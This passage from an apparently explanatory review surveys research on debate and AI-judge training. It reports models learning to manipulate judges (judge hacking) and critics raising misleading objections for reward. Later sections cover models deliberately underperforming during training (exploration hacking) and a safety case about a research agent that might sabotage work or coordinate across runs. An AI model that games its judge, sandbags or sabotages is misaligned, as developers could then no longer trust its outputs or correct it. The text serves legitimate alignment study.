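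At this gap, the estimate gives debate almost no advantage over guessing, since a judge that picks a side at random is right 50% of the time. Debate looks much better than the other games because random players almost never win those. The estimate is also an extrapolation from models whose general ratings covered a range of only 274 points, and the debates used just 20 questions from each of four collections. It shows how quickly a judge's advantage could disappear, but the exact percentage deserves little weight.

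### Testing a critic before relying on it

A critic can help one judge and do nothing for another, so Elasky and colleagues recommend a trial before anyone uses one to assign rewards:

1. Collect a sample of answers from the intended task and label each as right or wrong.
2. Have the judge assess every answer without a critic.
3. Have the critic assess the same answers, and compare its macro-F1 with the judge's.
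4. Run short debates and read the transcripts to see whether the judge checks objections or only repeats them.

They expect that more rounds of debate won't help if the critic scores no better than the judge, or if the judge doesn't check. Given the figures on rubber-stamping, another test would be to give the judge false objections and count how many it accepts.

The sample has to be fairly large. With 120 puzzles, the uncertainty interval around Gemini's 14-point gain ran from 6 to 23 points. Even with nearly a thousand programming problems, the experiment could not reliably detect a gain of 3 points. The trial also has to use the same models and prompt as the final system, because changing either shifted the result by several points.

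Labels are easy to get for programs with good tests, but not for the three-year research plan. A developer could run the trial on old plans whose outcomes are known, but would then have to assume that the critic's advantage carries over to new ones.

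## What happens when models are trained to win over the judge?

The AI judges in the previous section assessed models that nobody had trained to win their approval. Such training is a harder test for a judge, because the model learns to produce more of whatever the judge wrongly accepts. This can happen quickly. Suppose a judge accepts every answer in one misleading style but only 60% of the model's other answers, and 1% of answers start out in that style. If the model learns to imitate only the accepted answers in each round of training, the odds of the misleading style rise by a factor of 1/0.6 per round. The style accounts for about 11% of answers after five rounds and about 63% after ten.

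Persuasion may also carry over to new questions more easily than skill. In their 2026 experiment at Google DeepMind, Kenton and colleagues found that a model trained with an answer key earned much more reward on its training problems than on new ones. The difference was much smaller when a judge supplied the reward. They suggest that a judge makes the same exploitable errors on many questions, while mathematical skills are more specific to each question.

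### Training with no opponent

Two 2026 papers measure what happens when no challenger argues against the model. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school mathematics, using the model's own verdicts on its answers as the reward. The model had to answer without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy low. Over two rounds of training, the share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were right stayed at about 20%.

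Other judges, which had played no part in the training, also accepted more of the wrong answers.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The same Qwen model (4B) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama (8B) | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma (12B) | 76% | 92% |
| Larger Qwen model (14B) | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen 4B, Llama and Gemma all agreeing | 44% | 55% |

Using the three-judge panel as the reward made the problem worse. The panel came to accept 73% of the model's wrong answers, and the 14-billion-parameter judge, which was not on the panel, accepted 85%. When the reward came from the answer key instead, approval did not inflate, so the judge's errors caused the inflation.

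The harm from this training depends on how often the model is wrong. Zhou shows that the judge's approval rate can exceed the model's accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers. For a model that reasoned before answering and was right 84% of the time, the gap was only 9 percentage points after training.

Zhou also found that a judge told to recompute the answer still accepted 72% of wrong answers, but requiring it to write down its own answer before assessing the model's cut that to 1%. A judge that does this accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake independently. The rule doesn't help when the judge can't solve the problem itself. This judge could solve 93% of the problems it was given. On programming problems, the same rule helped larger judges but made the smallest one less accurate.

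In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models against several judges, in 12 pairings. None raised average accuracy on new problems by more than 4 percentage points, and some lowered it drastically. With one of the weaker judges, a model's accuracy fell from 33% to 2% while the judge's approval rose from 62% to nearly 100%. Training on the answer key raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points but produced no detectable gain in the smaller one's.

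A fluent solution with one mistake could fool even the best judge in the study. One problem asked for the total number of pictures drawn by three people, who drew 5, 8 and 28. The model explained every step correctly but gave the sum as 31 instead of 41, and the judge accepted the solution.

Kenton and colleagues hold that judge hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model. Wang tested whether the gap in ability determines how quickly a judge is fooled. If it does, a judge with a bigger advantage over the model should take longer to fool, but in one planned comparison it was fooled 3.5 times sooner. The extent to which a judge was fooled correlated with how well it could distinguish right from wrong answers at the start, but 12 pairings are too few to separate this explanation from the gap in ability. Only one judge was smaller than the model it judged, and it solved the problems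 about as well, so the study provides little evidence about judges that are clearly weaker than the model.

### Early self-play on hidden stories

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first positive result from training debaters. It used the hidden-story questions described earlier. Two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model argued for assigned answers, and a version of GPT-4-Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts judged them. Each debater's reward was the judge's confidence in its side.

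Training raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Training a consultant also made it more persuasive but did not make the judge more accurate. The debater learned to quote almost twice as many words from the story, while the consultant seems to have quoted less.

The opponent's replies probably contributed little. Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with three forms of consultancy, averaging their results over versions of the model from different stages of training.

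| What the judge reads | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant's case | 68% |
| A case for each answer, scored separately and then averaged | 72% |
| A case for each answer, side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Most of the advantage came from the judge seeing a case for each answer, since the consultants never saw each other's arguments. The judge was also as accurate after one-round debates, which had no replies, as after two-round ones. Arnesen and colleagues conclude that either the debaters weren't refuting each other properly or the judge wasn't using the refutations. Training against an opponent may still have helped by making unsupported claims less rewarding. When an untrained GPT-4o judged the same models, the debaters' gains carried over much better than the consultants'.

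### A generator, a critic and a frozen judge

Arnesen and colleagues assigned each debater an answer, so training could not improve the answers. Kenton and colleagues let the model choose its answer. One player, the generator, solves a competition mathematics problem, and the other, the critic, writes a critique of the solution. The judge then decides whether the generator's final answer is right.

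The generator and critic are the same Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model with different prompts. Both reason privately before writing. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights never change. It solves 66.7% of the held-out problems on its own. The generator starts slightly below that accuracy and soon passes it.

The judge gives eight separate verdicts on each exchange. The generator's reward r is the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's is 1 − r. If six of the eight favour the generator, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. Averaging reduces the effect of random errors, but not of an error the judge makes all eight times. Neither reward uses the true answer. The researchers used the answer key only to measure accuracy and, in one comparison run, as the reward.

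| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The answer key added 4.7 percentage points over the judge alone (77.3 − 72.6), and the critic added 2.1 (74.7 − 72.6), which is the 45% of the gap that Kenton and colleagues report as recovered. The percentage is less certain than it looks because the answer-key figure comes from a single run. If that run's true peak were 75.9%, the bottom of its uncertainty interval, the critic would have recovered about 65% of the gap.

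Two points is a small gain, but the difference after the peak matters more. Without a critic, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, and the judge's verdicts became less and less related to the truth. With a critic, accuracy levelled off near its peak and the verdicts stayed informative for much longer. When accuracy holds steady, it hardly matters when training stops, which helps developers who have no answer key and so can't tell when accuracy peaks.

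Kenton and colleagues checked for the cycling that Irving and colleagues had worried about by playing versions of the generator against critics from slightly earlier and later in training. The generator seemed to improve for about the first 40% of training and the critic for about the first 25%, with no clear cycling afterwards. Nobody knows why accuracy then stayed below the answer-key level.

Some of the stability could come from slower learning. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two-player training stable, and only half of each batch trained the generator. A run without a critic at the same reduced rate would help show how much of the stability this explains.

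When trained without a critic, the generator learned to add text meant to influence the judge rather than solve the problem. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained such text. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the generator still took shortcuts, but it didn't learn to manipulate the judge, and the judge kept working through the solution step by step.

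### Why the critic needed a word limit

When a critic is added, it can also be rewarded because of the judge's errors. In preliminary runs, critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long critiques. In their blog post, Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy collapsed. This makes sense, because if the judge rejects nearly everything, r is close to 0 for right and wrong solutions alike, and the generator learns almost nothing about which is better.

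To fix this, the researchers limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized longer ones. The critic could still reason privately at any length. All three limits gave similar results, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. Kenton and colleagues now think that debate training leads to judge hacking by default, unless something restricts the players. They attribute this partly to the order of play, because the critic can tailor its attack to a finished solution, while the generator has to prepare for any attack.

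A 150-word limit stops the critic from padding, but it may also leave too little room to explain a subtle error in a long proof. Competition problems with a single final answer don't show how serious this drawback is.

Instructing the critic to confirm correct solutions didn't keep it honest. Early in training it often confirmed them, but by the end it rarely did, and it behaved just like a critic instructed to attack. This happened because the reward favored misleading objections that changed verdicts. The critic gets 0 if it confirms a correct solution and all eight verdicts go to the generator, but 0.25 if it raises a misleading objection that changes two of them.

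In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues kept the generator's weights fixed and used the answer key to reward the critic for honesty. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for that, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the frozen judge to reach the correct verdict. So it could recognise a wrong answer but had trouble persuading the judge. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were either too noisy to learn from or too hard to change.

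The task may be partly responsible. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, and flawed reasoning can still reach a right answer. A judge shown a real flaw may therefore still have to solve the problem, which a critic should make unnecessary.

### A weaker judge and one more reply

To weaken the judge further, the researchers turned off its private reasoning and limited its response to fewer than fifty words. Without a critic, the generator hacked this judge very quickly. Adding a critic slowed the decline in the judge's accuracy, and letting the generator reply to the critique slowed it further. With both, the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the normal judge had been with a critique alone.

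The generator's reply had not helped the normal judge, which was already performing adequately without it, and later speeches added little in Elasky and colleagues' test-time debates. Extra rounds may help mainly when the judge can't work out the answer for itself. But in the extra rounds with the weakened judge, the critic mostly bluffed and the generator's replies became accusatory. The generator's first answers still improved, and a developer would keep only those.

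### When accuracy rises but the judge gets worse

Kenton and colleagues compare their result with a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues. Accuracy also rose in that experiment, but the critic learned to condemn solutions harshly whether or not they were wrong, and the judge rejected more and more of the correct ones.

A generator can improve even while the judge gets worse. Suppose the judge accepts only 10% of right answers and 3% of wrong ones. Its verdicts are poor, but right answers still receive more than three times as much reward on average as wrong ones. A training algorithm that compares several answers to the same problem can use that difference. Training breaks down when the difference disappears or reverses.

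| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | The starting model had room to improve | The starting model had nearly mastered them |
| Private reasoning | No limit on its length | At most 768 tokens |
| Critiques | At most 50 to 150 words | No comparably tight word limit |
| Judge during training | Stayed informative for longer | Rejected more correct answers |

The first row may matter most. If a generator is right on 95% of problems, the critic has a real error to report on only 5% of them, and on the rest it can win only by misleading the judge. In the DeepMind experiment, roughly a quarter to a third of solutions were wrong, so the critic could win more often by finding real errors. The length of the critiques probably mattered too, since the DeepMind critic also came to dominate when its critiques had no length limit. But the models and judges differed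 as well, and nobody has varied these features one at a time, so this explanation is tentative.

### Selecting answers instead of training

Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied the same question in 2026 without training any models. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to a problem, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some tests, 20 replies to each critique. A weaker model acted as the judge and scored every exchange. The researchers then calculated which solutions would result from best-of-n selection, in which a proposer draws n solutions at random and keeps the one the judge scored highest. A larger n imitates stronger training.

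For a solution that ranks k-th from the bottom among N, the probability of selection is

(k/N)^n − ((k − 1)/N)^n.

With 50 solutions and n = 10, the winner has a 65% chance of being one of the five that the judge scores highest, up from 10% without selection. If the judge's highest-scored solutions are mostly wrong, accuracy falls. The critic can be optimised in the same way, by choosing the critiques that lower the proposer's score the most.

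On programming problems, selecting only for the judge's approval raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the drop in accuracy. Letting the proposer reply to the critique helped further on programming and grid puzzles, but hurt on formal proofs in Lean. On programming and grid puzzles, debate also worked better than giving the proposer a similar number of extra thinking tokens.

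Optimising the critic made no detectable difference, so nearly all of the critic's effect came from prompting alone. Kenton and colleagues found the opposite in preliminary runs. Critics that did not train alongside the generator were no better than having no critic, and sometimes worse. They conclude that training the two together is essential.

Differences in method may explain much of this disagreement. Best-of-n selection can only choose among solutions that the original model writes, and it treats each problem separately. In reinforcement learning, the generator is trained against the same frozen critic on thousands of problems and can gradually learn what that critic overlooks. A critic that is good enough against ten samples could still fail against such a generator. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't detect tricks that work across questions and that the benefits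 of a trained critic might appear only under stronger optimisation. Its main results also cover only 28 problems, and its debaters had their private reasoning turned off, so a critic sometimes raised several false objections before reaching the real one.

### Models that hold back during training

All these experiments assume that the models try to win. A model could instead avoid behaviour that training would reward, so that training never reinforces it, which researchers call exploration hacking. In a September 2026 report, Brown, Kirch and colleagues built models to underperform on health questions and tested whether debate training would correct them.

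In their first experiment, a critic had learned to accept lies about health. It earned a reward of 1 for catching a lie. If it accepted one, it earned 0 if the judge noticed and 1 otherwise. The judge noticed with probability c, so accepting a lie earned 1 − c on average, and catching it earned only c more. That advantage is 1 with a perfect judge and 0.1 with a judge that notices one lie in ten. As expected, the critic recovered more slowly with weaker judges. Even with a perfect judge, it was catching only 74% of the lies at the last check during training, though the rate was still rising.

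In the second experiment, two copies of a model debated multiple-choice questions, instructed to answer health questions wrongly and all others normally. Accuracy recovered more slowly on health questions, and more slowly still when the debates were longer. The judges usually penalised the wrong answers, and the debaters were not colluding to fool them, although Brown and colleagues had expected collusion.

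Learning had failed to transfer between topics. Without the instruction, training on other subjects improved the health answers almost as much as training on health itself. With the instruction, improvement on other subjects barely carried over, and only about 14% of the training questions were on health. When half the questions were on health, both groups recovered at the same rate.

This helps to explain why Kenton and colleagues got a more reassuring result in a similar test. They told the generator to give wrong answers, but training overrode the instruction, and accuracy then peaked at about the usual level. Their instruction applied to every problem, so every generator turn trained the model to abandon it. A model that held back only on a rare kind of question would get much less of this training. Both tests used fairly crude forms of misbehaviour, and neither shows how often a model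 would start to hold back without being told to.

### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what such an argument would need if a developer relied on debate training. Its example is a slightly superhuman agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for instance by faking results. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre.

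The case rests on four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium of the game.
2. At that equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate from drifting upwards.
4. The setting can tolerate that many errors.

Buhl and colleagues say that the argument is not strong with current techniques. The training experiments bear mainly on the first two claims.

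For the first, a developer has to show that training hasn't merely stalled. Learning levelled off in the DeepMind experiment, but accuracy was still below the answer-key level, so the generator may have missed a better strategy. Buhl and colleagues also want evidence that the models aren't avoiding strategies that would earn more, and say nobody yet knows how to get it robustly. The health experiments make this requirement look more pressing, since a model can keep underperforming on a rare topic while its overall results improve. One test they propose is to freeze the first debater and train its opponent further. If the first debater's reward falls a lot, the opponent had been missing good attacks. With a judge like DeepMind's, though, the reward could also fall because the opponent had found a new way to mislead the judge.

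The second claim requires human judgements, or a model's imitation of them, to be free of large systematic errors. Buhl and colleagues consider good human input one of the hardest parts of the case, and the experiments support that concern. In the DeepMind runs, a preference for long critiques alone ruined training until the researchers limited critique length. They noticed the problem because they had an answer key and could see accuracy collapse. Carro and colleagues also describe preventing exploitation of the judge as an open problem for debate training. None of these experiments used human judges during training.

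The second claim also requires a protocol that copes with obfuscated arguments. The DeepMind debates did not test this, because they had at most one critique and one reply and never split a claim into smaller ones.

The third claim has only indirect support. A developer would want accuracy to hold steady over many training steps in a system that keeps training while in use, but the DeepMind problems were of the same kind throughout, and research tasks would change.

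No experiment here tests the fourth claim, which depends on how bad actions are distributed across runs. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run and 0.1% of them are bad, an average of one per run. If sabotage requires ten bad actions in the same run and they occur at random, the chance of sabotage in any run is about one in nine million. But an agent that behaved perfectly in 99 runs and took 100 bad actions in the next would have the same average, with more than enough bad actions in that run for sabotage. Resetting the data centre makes it harder for the agent to coordinate across runs. Buhl and colleagues warn that copies of the same model might still coordinate without communicating, and their argument does not cover settings where a single bad action could be catastrophic.
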